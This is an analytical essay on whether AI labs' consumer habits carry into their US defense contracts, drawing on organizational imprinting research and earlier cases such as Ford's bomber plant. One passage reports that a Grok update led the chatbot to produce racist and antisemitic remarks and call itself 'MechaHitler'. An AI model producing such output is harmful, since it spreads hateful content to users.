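# Do commercial AI labs' founding routines persist when they enter defense work?

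## The labs, their habits and their entry into defense work

Commercial AI labs are companies that build large AI models and sell the use of them. Their main product is the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, awarded contracts to four labs best known for their chatbots: Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). The Trump administration has since started calling the department the Department of War.

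Organizational researchers have long observed that firms keep habits from their early years after the reasons for them have gone. Commercial AI labs formed their routines in a commercial setting, then moved into defense work, where an error can kill. Evidence could in principle settle which routines the labs kept and whether those routines made the military systems more or less safe.

Showing that a habit persisted requires evidence that the lab had it before the defense work began and that it appears in the lab's work for the military, not only in its press releases. There must also be some reason to think the lab brought the habit with it, since the military might have asked for it anyway. This last condition is the hardest to meet because the Pentagon has been publicly asking for speed and commercial convenience. Nobody seems to have measured any of this inside the labs. The available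 evidence consists of company statements, contract documents, official announcements and press reports, which are much better for establishing dates than causes.

### Product habits and military safety practice

A routine is a repeated, recognizable pattern of action that several people in an organization carry out. A release meeting that reaches the same kind of decision whoever attends is a routine, but one engineer's preference for shipping on Fridays is not. Imprinting is the process by which an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short formative period and keeps them after the surroundings change.

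Consumer software companies tend to share three habits. Rapid iteration means releasing early, learning from use and updating often, which makes sense when a bad release does little harm and the company can reverse it the same day. Metric optimization means steering a product by a few measured numbers, such as usage or user ratings. For example, a team shows two versions to two groups of users and keeps the one with the better number. Frictionless design means removing steps, delays and refusals between a user's request and the result, as in one-click purchasing or a chatbot that answers immediately, without a warning or question first. None of these habits is careless in itself. Frequent updates also deliver repairs quickly, and a company can choose an accident rate as the number it tries to improve.

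The military developed its safety practices around aircraft, missiles and munitions, and most of the work happens before anyone uses the system. System safety is the engineering discipline of identifying hazards, estimating their risk and showing that the controls on them work. Under the Pentagon's long-standing standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by severity and probability. They then reduce the risk through redesign where possible, and otherwise through warnings and training. Someone of sufficient rank must formally accept the remaining risk. Test and evaluation is the military's formal process for finding out whether a system works and is safe, before and during fielding. Developmental tests check the system against its specification, while in operational tests ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions.

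Software also needs an authority to operate, a senior official's signed decision that it may run on a military network, made after a review of its security controls. Requirements rise with the sensitivity of the data, which the Pentagon grades by "Impact Level". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) gives Impact Level 5 (IL5) as the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. IL6 covers information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and IL7 covers more sensitive material. These reviews deal mostly with intrusion and leaks, so a model can pass them and still give wrong answers.

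Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites the same directive for its demand of "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred instead to "human responsibility for the use of force", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A commander can be responsible for a strike without having looked at the particular target, whereas judgment requires that somebody thought about it. The directive also governs weapon systems, but much of what the labs supply is decision-support software, which gathers data and recommends options to a human who decides.

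Frequent model updates fit badly with military testing, because a hazard analysis or an operational test describes only one version of a system. If the vendor replaces the model a month later, strictly speaking nobody has tested the version in use. The military must then test again, trust that the change was harmless, or keep the old version while the vendor updates the commercial one.

### Founding purposes

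Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 around a search engine, and advertising soon paid for it. Google developed all three product habits itself. Its early list of corporate principles includes the maxim that fast is better than slow and the boast that Google may be the only company that wants visitors to leave its website as quickly as possible. Google labeled Gmail, its email service, "beta" for five years.

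Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to research general-purpose AI. The lab tested its work on games and had almost no consumer product. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google's own Brain research team to form Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. The Gemini that soldiers use therefore comes from a research lab inside an advertising company, so a habit reflected in it could have come from DeepMind or from Google.

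OpenAI began further still from the consumer market. The founding statement from OpenAI (2015) describes a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no users or sales. The founders strongly encouraged researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, of which the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Some of its leaders came from business. Greg Brockman, the first chief technology officer, had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe. Altman, a co-chair, was then running Y Combinator, a start-up investor well known for telling founders to launch early and talk to users. Y Combinator's research arm was also a donor. These people may have brought their habits to OpenAI before it had a product, but the statement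 doesn't prove that they did.

Even OpenAI's founding text has changed a little. On the day of the announcement, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. In that copy, the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible", without "safely". This change is a good reason to prefer documents from the time over a company's later account of itself, though one missing adverb is thin evidence of how a company behaves.

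That preference matters most for the habit OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems, watching how people use them and refining the safety measures on that evidence. This is a form of rapid iteration that OpenAI justifies on safety grounds. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes it as treating safety like a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". It also explains how the company came to the idea, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI says it used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump, so it treated existing systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Its example is GPT-2, a language model of February 2019 that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. By this account,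 iterative deployment replaced an earlier habit of caution.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the document but criticized the company for rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". The record from 2019 partly supports his criticism. In a follow-up six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI described a "staged release strategy". It had released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and later one with 774 million. It planned to release the full model, with 1,558 million, a few months later unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the smaller model changed the plan.

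OpenAI was therefore already learning from use between releases three years before ChatGPT, so the habit probably comes partly from its research period. At each stage in 2019, the evidence could have led OpenAI to stop, and stopping would have done the company little harm. Once a product has many paying users and close rivals, the company can continue the same cycle of release and repair, but it is much harder to stop.

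Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it sold access to its models mainly to software developers. By a widely cited estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Google and the younger labs hurried to release their own chatbots.

This was a change of course for Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021 as an AI safety research company. Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety" that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out.

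Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when chatbots were already a mass market. Among the newer labs, it is the one whose founding habits and consumer habits are plainly the same. Its launch notice for Grok that November shows both rapid iteration and frictionless design. xAI released Grok as an early beta after two months of training, told users to expect improvement every week with their help, and advertised that Grok would answer questions that most other systems rejected.

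At most of the labs, the founding routines differ from the consumer routines, so anyone claiming that routines persist has to specify which ones. Open publication and cautious, staged releases in OpenAI's military work would be signs that its founding routines had lasted. Weekly updates and usage targets would instead reflect a later and much shorter period. OpenAI had been in the mass market for about two and a half years when it won its July 2025 contract, and xAI for less than two. The concept of imprinting is also hard to apply here, because in the strict sense it means that a habit outlasts the surroundings in which it formed, and the labs are still in the consumer market. They run the chatbots and the military versions at the same time, often on closely related models, so a consumer habit in the military product may simply be current practice carried over from the larger business.

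### From first contracts to classified networks

Google was the first of these companies to do AI work for the Pentagon. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, a program to develop software that finds objects in drone footage, and it withdrew the following year after employees protested. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, and Google dropped a comparable pledge in 2025. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists the company's earlier work helping cyber defenders through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and its pilot program with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the military's adoption of AI. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies.

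The common starting point is July 14, 2025, when CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the companies may have earned less. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first" and offered the awards as proof that Pentagon buying could keep up with the technology.

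xAI unveiled a product line called Grok for Government straight afterwards. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, set the news beside a recent embarrassment: an update had led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and, in one instance, to call itself "MechaHitler". This is about as clear a failure of rapid iteration as the consumer market has produced, and it did not hold up the award. It would be a further step to say that the same way of releasing updates governs the version the military gets, and the episode alone gives no evidence for that.

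Documents from these deals suggest that the Pentagon may have invited at least one of the labs' habits, rapid iteration. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements list "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" as a hoped-for result, for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The four companies are rivals, so the identical wording suggests a government template. If so, the Pentagon wrote rapid iteration into the agreements from the start.

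In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini went live first, and officials said the others would soon follow. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to the portal. ChatGPT and Grok both arrived on August 31, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

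Almost seven months is a long time for a consumer lab, and at least some of it went to a military requirement that the lab could not skip. The requirement seems to have changed the timing more than the product. Vincent quotes the Pentagon's announcement that ChatGPT Mil "brings a familiar commercial experience" to the portal, built around chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, with more features to come. Government users did lose some of the convenience. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports one official's account that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer replaced four hours of work on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

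On classified networks, however, Anthropic's model came first. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Early in 2026, negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk.

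OpenAI reached its own classified agreement on February 27. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept. In a defense of the deal published the next day, OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". OpenAI may have approached classified work slowly and still signed in a hurry, though a company explaining a deal under criticism has every reason to stress the slow approach. By March 2, OpenAI had added new wording on domestic surveillance. This may reflect the product habit of releasing, gathering feedback and patching, applied to a contract, but a firm with no consumer business might have done the same under that much public pressure.

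The Pentagon then widened access, naming eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that would deploy their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to May 1, 2026 and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI. The merger put xAI, the youngest of the labs, inside a rocket company that had worked for the military for years, so it is even harder to tell whether a military Grok would reflect xAI's habits or SpaceX's.

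By September the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, Vincent reported. That included everything on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting, where people now use ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal, in the first five months, and Graham (2026) reported in September that the portal had more than 2 million users in one week.

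Anthropic is still contesting its exclusion. Two designations under different laws are in dispute, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government in one case. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

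## How founding conditions and routines persist in organizations

Before AI labs existed, organizational researchers studied whether companies carry their early habits into new circumstances, looking at firms that ranged from a German microscope maker to Silicon Valley start-ups. Their results suggest that early arrangements often last and that changing them tends to hurt the firm, but many firms change them anyway. Early habits are therefore less fixed than popular talk of a company's "DNA" implies.

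### What imprinting means

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe started this line of research with his 1965 essay "Social Structure and Organizations". He observed that organizations of one type tend to appear in bursts, when the technology, money and labor they need become available together. They adopt the structure that suits that moment, and decades later they still resemble other organizations founded in the same period. In the mid-twentieth century, farming and retail trade, which took shape before the factory, still relied heavily on family members and the self-employed, while industries that formed later employed salaried clerks.

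Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an old structure might survive. It may still be the best way to do the job. People may have acquired an interest in it, along with beliefs that justify it. Or the organization may face so little competition that it can survive despite being worse than the alternatives. Only the second reason amounts to habit in the ordinary sense. If an AI lab still releases software early because doing so still works, we don't need a theory of imprinting to explain the practice.

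Later researchers, not Stinchcombe, called this imprinting. They took the word from biology, where it describes how a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees. *Imprinting*, a 2013 review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, gives a widely used definition with three parts: an organization goes through a sensitive period, a time of transition when it is unusually open to outside influence; it develops features that reflect its surroundings; and those features persist "despite significant environmental changes in subsequent periods". *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) quotes that last phrase from the review. The third part is the hardest to establish, because until a practice has faced new conditions, an observer can't tell whether it is an imprint or simply a sensible response to the old ones.

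In Marquis and Tilcsik's account, an organization can have several sensitive periods, for example during a merger or a crisis. Reimprinting happens when an organization forms a new lasting imprint in one of these later periods, either adding to the old imprint or replacing it.

Favero and colleagues argue that many of these researchers measure conditions at founding and an outcome years later, then assume that imprinting happened in between. They also argue that describing an environment as "stamping" itself on a firm leaves out the people involved. Founders choose what to copy from their surroundings, and other people in the firm may resist those choices or push for different ones.

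Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, traced how imprinting worked in one firm, the optical instrument maker Carl Zeiss, using its archives from 1846 to 1990. Zeiss, the founder, insisted on high precision and wanted to design microscopes from scientific principles instead of by trial and error. He needed help with the science, and the physicist Ernst Abbe joined him in 1866. By 1872 Abbe had worked out a theory of the microscope that made such design possible. In Becker's account, the two men turned their ideas into lasting features of the firm through early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules. For instance, they created jobs for calculation and technical drawing, and the people in those jobs learned a particular way of doing them.

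After the Second World War, Zeiss lost its patent documents, its technical drawings and many of its employees. The US Army took 77 of its most important staff from Jena to the American zone, where they started a West German Zeiss company. They rebuilt parts of the old organization, including those for precision work and science-based design. This is unusually strong evidence of persistence, because the surroundings had changed drastically and the paperwork was gone. The staff presumably remembered much of the know-how.

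But Becker chose Zeiss partly because its features had lasted so remarkably long, so the case can show how imprinting happens but not how often. For AI labs, the more useful detail may be that Abbe arrived twenty years after the founding. Becker treats the move from craft to science as a second sensitive period, so a habit can count as an imprint even if it began well after the company did.

### Why early arrangements last

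Organizational researchers usually start with inertia. In 1984 Michael Hannan and John Freeman named four core features that organizations find hard to change: mission, form of authority, core technology and marketing strategy, which includes how the organization deals with customers. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, add that changing a core feature disrupts work and also confuses, and often angers, people inside and outside who thought they knew what kind of organization it was. Hannan and Freeman ranked mission as the hardest of the four to change and marketing strategy as the easiest. Their ranking is a small reason to doubt that the habits a lab formed while serving consumers would survive a move to a military customer, at least the habits that concern how it treats its users.

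A practice becomes institutionalized when people take it for granted and stop asking what it is for. New employees learn it as the way things are done, from colleagues who learned it the same way. Schein (1983) treats founders as the main source of such taken-for-granted assumptions and examines what happens to those assumptions when professional managers take over.

Hiring reinforces the pattern, because founders choose people who suit their way of working and those people choose others like themselves. Investment in existing skills also reinforces it. For example, a software company that releases every week will buy automated testing tools and hire engineers who are good at quick repairs. This makes each weekly release cheaper and a six-month release look more wasteful. A firm's first strategy is also more likely to last when the department behind it has a lot of influence and the founding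 managers keep a large share of the ownership, according to 1989 research by Warren Boeker, cited by Favero and colleagues.

### How routines store know-how

These forces explain why people might want to keep a practice, but not how a firm can keep doing something that nobody has fully written down. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm retains a routine mainly by performing it. Each employee knows one part of the routine and the cue to perform it, such as a form arriving or a colleague's message. The whole routine lasts only while people keep performing it.

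Nelson and Winter also compared a routine to a truce. In a release process, for example, the product team and the safety team have settled who may delay a launch and for how long. Changing the process would reopen that argument, so people may keep even a poor routine to avoid another fight.

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan examined how routines form in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994). They had pairs of people play a game with six cards, the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs, in which the aim was to get the two of hearts into a target space on the board. One player could swap a card into the target only if it matched the color of the card already there, and the other only if it matched the number. The partners could not talk. When the four of clubs was in the target, one partner had to set up the other's move. The color player could put down the two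 of clubs, which let the number player finish with the two of hearts, or the number player could put down the four of hearts, which let the color player finish.

With practice the pairs became faster and more reliable, and settled into repeated sequences of moves. They sometimes used a familiar sequence on a hand where another would have been quicker. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stored their half of the routine in procedural memory, which people also use to ride a bicycle and which is largely automatic and hard to put into words. In 1997, Massimo Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo used the same game and trained different pairs on hands that favored different solutions. Many pairs stuck with the solution they had learned first, even where it was the worse choice. This is something like imprinting on a small scale, although the pairs had no manager who could order them to change.

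Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), distinguished the idea of a routine, which is the general pattern people have in mind, from its performance, which is what particular people do on a particular day. Performances vary, and a variation that works can alter the idea. A routine can therefore change a good deal while everyone believes they are following it as usual. Written procedures are separate from both the idea and the performance, and people may ignore them.

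Outsiders mostly see the labs' written procedures and stated ideas, such as OpenAI's commitment to iterative deployment. Finding that phrase in a defense announcement proves very little about whether the routine reached the company's military work. To know that, one would have to know whether anyone there has changed or delayed a military release because of what earlier users reported.

### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

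The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies measured what happens when young technology firms depart from their founders' plans. Starting in 1994, its researchers recruited 177 independent firms in Silicon Valley, in fields such as software, semiconductors and medical technology. Nearly all were no more than ten years old, and each had at least ten employees. The researchers asked founders whether they had started with an organizational model or blueprint in mind, and asked the current chief executives about the firm today. They coded the answers by what ties employees to the firm, how the firm selects them and how it controls their work. These three dimensions allow 36 combinations, but the coherent answers clustered in five.

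| Blueprint | What ties employees to the firm | Basis for selection | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Specific skills | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Specific skills | Formal procedures |
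| Autocracy | Money | Specific skills | Direct oversight |

The researchers could compare 156 founders' answers with those of a current chief executive. Of these founders, 49 had the engineering blueprint and 70 fitted none of the five blueprints.

*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) covers the first 100 firms and shows that a founder's blueprint helped predict which personnel policies the firm adopted, when it adopted them and how soon it appointed a full-time personnel manager. In a later analysis, the founder's blueprint also predicted how heavily the firm relied on managers and administrators years afterwards, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This makes it less likely that founders were adjusting their memories to fit what their firms had become. If people had been tailoring their answers to the present, the current executives' answers should have fitted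 it better.

Yet about half of the 156 firms changed at least one of the three elements, though about 60% stayed in the same broad category. Only eight founders had described a bureaucracy, compared with 26 of the current chief executives. Young firms seem to grow more formal as they age, so a lab that adds paperwork after winning a military contract may simply be doing so because it is getting older.

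Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, examined how these changes affected staff turnover, the share of employees who leave in a year. Turnover averaged about 13% in the 101 firms with usable figures for 1991 to 1995, and it was higher the more elements of the blueprint had changed. They put the gap between firms that had changed nothing and firms that had changed all three elements at 3.92 percentage points, but this looks like a slip. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, and 3.92 is the square of the added effect alone, without the constant. With the constant included, the equation gives about 7% a year for an unchanged firm and 21% for a completely changed one, a gap of about 14 points.

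This comparison leaves out other differences between firms, but the effect remained strong when the researchers accounted for size, age, industry and changes of chief executive. Long-serving employees seem to have been the ones leaving. With each changed element, the share of staff who had been at the firm for five years or more was between four and five percentage points lower, and the share of very recent hires was about five points higher. If employees carry routines in procedural memory, a change that drives out long-serving staff also removes many of the people who could have kept the old routines going.

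Hannan and colleagues followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the rate at which firms still in business failed. Hiring an outside chief executive did not by itself appreciably change that rate. Changing the blueprint had no significant effect on whether a firm went public. Among the 42 firms that did so during the study, market value grew about 5% less per month at those that had changed the blueprint but kept an inside chief executive.

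The failure result rests on only 28 cases, and the researchers didn't know exactly when each blueprint had changed. Firms in trouble may also be more likely both to reorganize and to lose staff. Baron and Hannan's team accounted for downsizings, financial or legal turmoil and executive departures, and the effect on turnover remained. They still called their findings on changed blueprints "suggestive, not definitive", which seems right.

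The Stanford findings may also be of limited relevance here, because the researchers measured ideas about employment, not ways of releasing or testing software. A lab could keep its founders' approach to hiring and control while completely rewriting how it tests a model for the military. The results give reason to expect trouble when a company changes something central to its identity, but they don't establish that release habits are that central.

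### How imprints fade, build up and find new uses

Some evidence against simple persistence comes from the Stanford project itself. Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996), in *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, studied 100 of the firms and found that the founders' employment models suited their business strategies well at the start. The fit then deteriorated because firms changed their employment models. The firms were in their first decade or so, when the founder's influence should have been strongest.

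According to the research that Favero and colleagues review, imprints can fade when management changes, when results are poor or when a firm looks far afield for new ideas. They can also grow stronger as people commit further to a course they have already chosen. An imprint can mix with a later one, or survive but serve a new purpose.

De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture, a business with a social purpose, whose founders left soon after starting it. The remaining members kept the founders' imprint alive, while the new leaders reworked it and added new elements. This produced what the researchers call a "sedimented" imprint, built up in layers. The original imprint lasted, but its function and appearance changed. A study of one venture can't show how typical this is, but it does show that an imprint can persist and change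 at the same time. OpenAI's staged releases may be an example. In 2019 they were a way of holding a model back, and a similar cycle of releasing and learning later became a reason to put products in front of the public.

Spin-offs make layering easier to see because their first employees bring routines from a previous employer. In *Continuity and change in a spin-off venture* (2012), Simone Ferriani, Elizabeth Garnsey and Gianni Lorenzoni studied ARM, a chip designer formed in 1990 around engineers from Acorn, a British maker of home computers. The engineers brought Acorn's methods of processor design, which lasted even as the business changed. ARM licensed its designs to other companies instead of making computers, and this required different relations with customers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, may have started similarly, in which case some of its early routines would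 be older than the company.

### Which period formed the labs' habits?

Founding is the obvious candidate for a sensitive period, and it fits xAI well because the company's founding and consumer habits are the same. At OpenAI and Anthropic, founding would have left research routines instead. The surroundings of those routines really changed when the two companies began selling to the public, so they offer a fairer test of imprinting than the consumer habits do.

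The rush to release chatbots in late 2022 and 2023 is a more likely source of rapid iteration, metric optimization and frictionless design at OpenAI and Anthropic. Within months these labs had a new kind of user, a new source of income and rivals releasing similar products. This resembles Zeiss's shift from craft to science more than a founding. People who joined during the rush would have come to see its pace as normal, adding their habits to the research routines without necessarily replacing them. Google merged its two AI research groups in the same period, and a merger can itself be a sensitive period. This account fits the theory well, but it is an inference that would need hiring records and accounts of how release decisions changed to confirm it.

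A lab's first military contract could be a sensitive period too, in which the lab absorbs the Pentagon's routines instead of bringing its own. It is too early to call any effect of the 2025 contracts a lasting imprint, since nobody can yet know what would remain if the military customer left. The contracts are also probably too small to reshape a whole lab.

A lab's founding routines are more likely to change in its government team than in its consumer teams, which might carry on as before. The government team is new and depends on one very large customer. It is a little like a spin-off, in that members transferred from the consumer business would bring that business's routines and the Pentagon would supply new ones. Studying whether routines persist in military work therefore requires knowing who works on the government team and where they came from, which the labs rarely disclose.

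### Four explanations of the same behavior

If a lab replaces the model behind a military chatbot every month, an outsider would have difficulty telling why. The lab may have brought the habit from its consumer business, the Pentagon may have asked for monthly updates, investors may be pressing for speed, or the Pentagon may have picked this lab because it already worked that way.

If the habit of monthly updates persisted, it should be older than the defense work, and differences between labs should depend more on their histories than on their contracts. The habit should also appear where the military doesn't care how often the model changes, and even where it would prefer fewer updates. The habit should be hard to end. Managers might order a slower schedule and find engineers returning to the old one, much as the card players returned to a familiar sequence on a hand it didn't suit. It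 should also weaken as the people who learned it leave. If a lab could drop monthly updates in a week, without argument or resignations, they were probably a policy that suited it at the time rather than an imprint.

Customer demand could explain the lab's monthly updates even if no founding routine has persisted. In that case, the lab updates monthly because the Pentagon wants it to, and the timing should follow the terms of the contract. Older defense contractors with no consumer business should do much the same under the same terms. The lab should also behave differently toward customers with other needs, such as a bank that wants one tested version to stay in place for a year. If the Pentagon began to demand a stable version, the monthly updates should stop fairly soon.

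Investors can change a firm's habits directly. Baron and colleagues note that venture capitalists, who fund young firms in return for part ownership, often use their board seats to insist on new managers or new routines when a firm does poorly. If investors are responsible for the monthly updates, the pace should quicken before the lab raises money or sells shares, in both civilian and military products. Google offers a partial comparison because it can pay for much of its AI work from its own profits, though it also has shareholders to satisfy. Investors do not always favor speed. Among the Stanford firms, those whose chief executives favored bureaucracy were more likely to have venture capital and had usually had it longer, and the researchers suspected that investors had encouraged the formality. An investor worried about lawsuits or losing a government contract might want a lab to slow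 down.

Under a selection explanation, the Pentagon awards contracts to companies whose habits already suit it, so labs need neither change nor resist change. If so, the firms it chose should differ from those it passed over before any contract begins. When the military's preferences shift, it should replace vendors more often than vendors change their habits. The Pentagon's move away from Claude on classified networks fits this pattern, although that dispute concerned limits on use, not the speed of releases.

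Selection and persistence are easy to confuse because both imply that a lab's habits came before its contract. Selection also depends on some persistence, since a buyer can choose a company for its habits only if they are likely to last beyond the signing. Hannan and Freeman argued similarly that because organizations change slowly, the mix of organizations in an industry changes largely as some fail and others replace them. Distinguishing selection from persistence would require following a lab after its contract begins to see what it does when the Pentagon wants something new.

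These explanations can also work together. A habit that began in the consumer market might have faded in defense work if the Pentagon had not rewarded it. Founding conditions would then explain how the habit began, and the Pentagon's demand would explain why it lasted. The distinction still matters in practice, because if demand sustains the habit, the Pentagon can change it by writing a different contract. If the habit depends on the staff's skills and expectations, a new contract clause may change the lab's paperwork but have little effect on how it works.

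For this reason, cases where the customer wants what the lab already does by habit are nearly useless as evidence of persistence. Rapid iteration is often such a case, since the 2025 agreements include "iterative refinement" as an aim. Cases where the customer wants something else are more informative. If the Pentagon asked a lab to leave one version of a model in place for a year of operational testing, and the lab's engineers kept trying to update it, that would be better evidence of persistence than quick releases the Pentagon had requested.

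## Earlier firms that moved between commercial and military work

Companies have moved between commercial and military work many times, and sometimes the new customer wanted something that the old routine did not provide. Habit explains Ford's case fairly well, the streetcar and bus cases badly, and the others only in part. People often blame habit in retelling these episodes, saying that a car company could not cope with a changing airplane or that a helicopter company could not build a streetcar.

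### Ford's bomber plant

By 1941 Ford had been building cars on moving assembly lines for nearly thirty years. The method depended on settling the design first. Engineers broke the product into parts and built special tools for each one, and the factory then made enough identical copies to recover the cost of the tools. Airplane makers did much more by hand. When Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited one of their plants, he saw no sign of mass production. He promised that Ford could build one B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber, every hour.

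Ford built the bombers at a factory near Detroit. Sorensen's team divided the plane into 11 major assemblies, divided those into 69 subassemblies, and planned the order of work around them, according to The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Established aircraft manufacturers thought the promised production rate was preposterous.

For two years the doubters seemed to be right. Crews fighting in different parts of the world needed different equipment, and the government kept changing the B-24. Each change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. The Henry Ford records that critics called the Willow Run plant "Will it Run". In September 1943 a command within the Army Air Forces suggested that the government take over the plant, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. By the end of that year, the plant had finished only 1,315 complete aircraft.

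Output then rose steeply. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* gives a rate of one airplane every 63 minutes by March 1944. Production peaked that August at 428 bombers. At 63 minutes each, 428 bombers would take about 450 hours, so the museum must be counting only the hours the plant worked. According to History of War, Ford had built 6,791 complete aircraft by the end of the war, and 1,893 kits for other factories to assemble.

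The military made this easier by moving many of the changes out of the factories. According to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020), it let factories mass-produce a "semi-frozen design" and set up separate modification centers, where other workers made the latest changes to finished planes. The military had rearranged its own work around the fixed design. Willow Run is a fairly good case of persistence because Ford's routine was decades older than the bomber contract, and Ford held to it while the military wanted something else and the delays were badly hurting both of them.

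Some of the delay came from staffing a new factory with people who had never built an airplane, which would have slowed any company. Ford had to teach riveters and other specialists in classrooms at the plant. Other manufacturers also struggled to combine quantity with frequent design changes. The historian Jonathan Zeitlin's 1995 article "Flexibility and Mass Production at War" compares how manufacturers in Britain, Germany and the United States dealt with the problem. British firms greatly increased their output without organizing purely for mass production, and *British Military Aircraft Production 1935-1941* credits them with keeping "a high degree of flexibility". Ford's habits probably explain how it responded to the design changes, but the changes would have been a problem for anyone working at that scale.

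Selection also played a part, because the government wanted a huge number of planes and hired Ford, the company best known for mass production. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, puts American output at about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944. Over those years the whole industry moved from handwork to mass production. The government was encouraging that change everywhere, and Ford brought an unusually rigid version of the method.

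### Aerospace companies build streetcars and buses

Some aerospace firms moved from military to commercial work in the 1970s, when military orders were shrinking after the Vietnam War and the federal government was helping cities replace worn-out transit vehicles. Boeing's Vertol division, which made helicopters, designed a new streetcar for Boston and San Francisco. *New United States Standard Light Rail Vehicle*, a 1974 paper, promoted the car's "tough and lightweight" body and the latest electronic motor control. The cars broke down often. The engineers may have kept designing as they did for aircraft, which are light and complicated and get constant attention from skilled mechanics.

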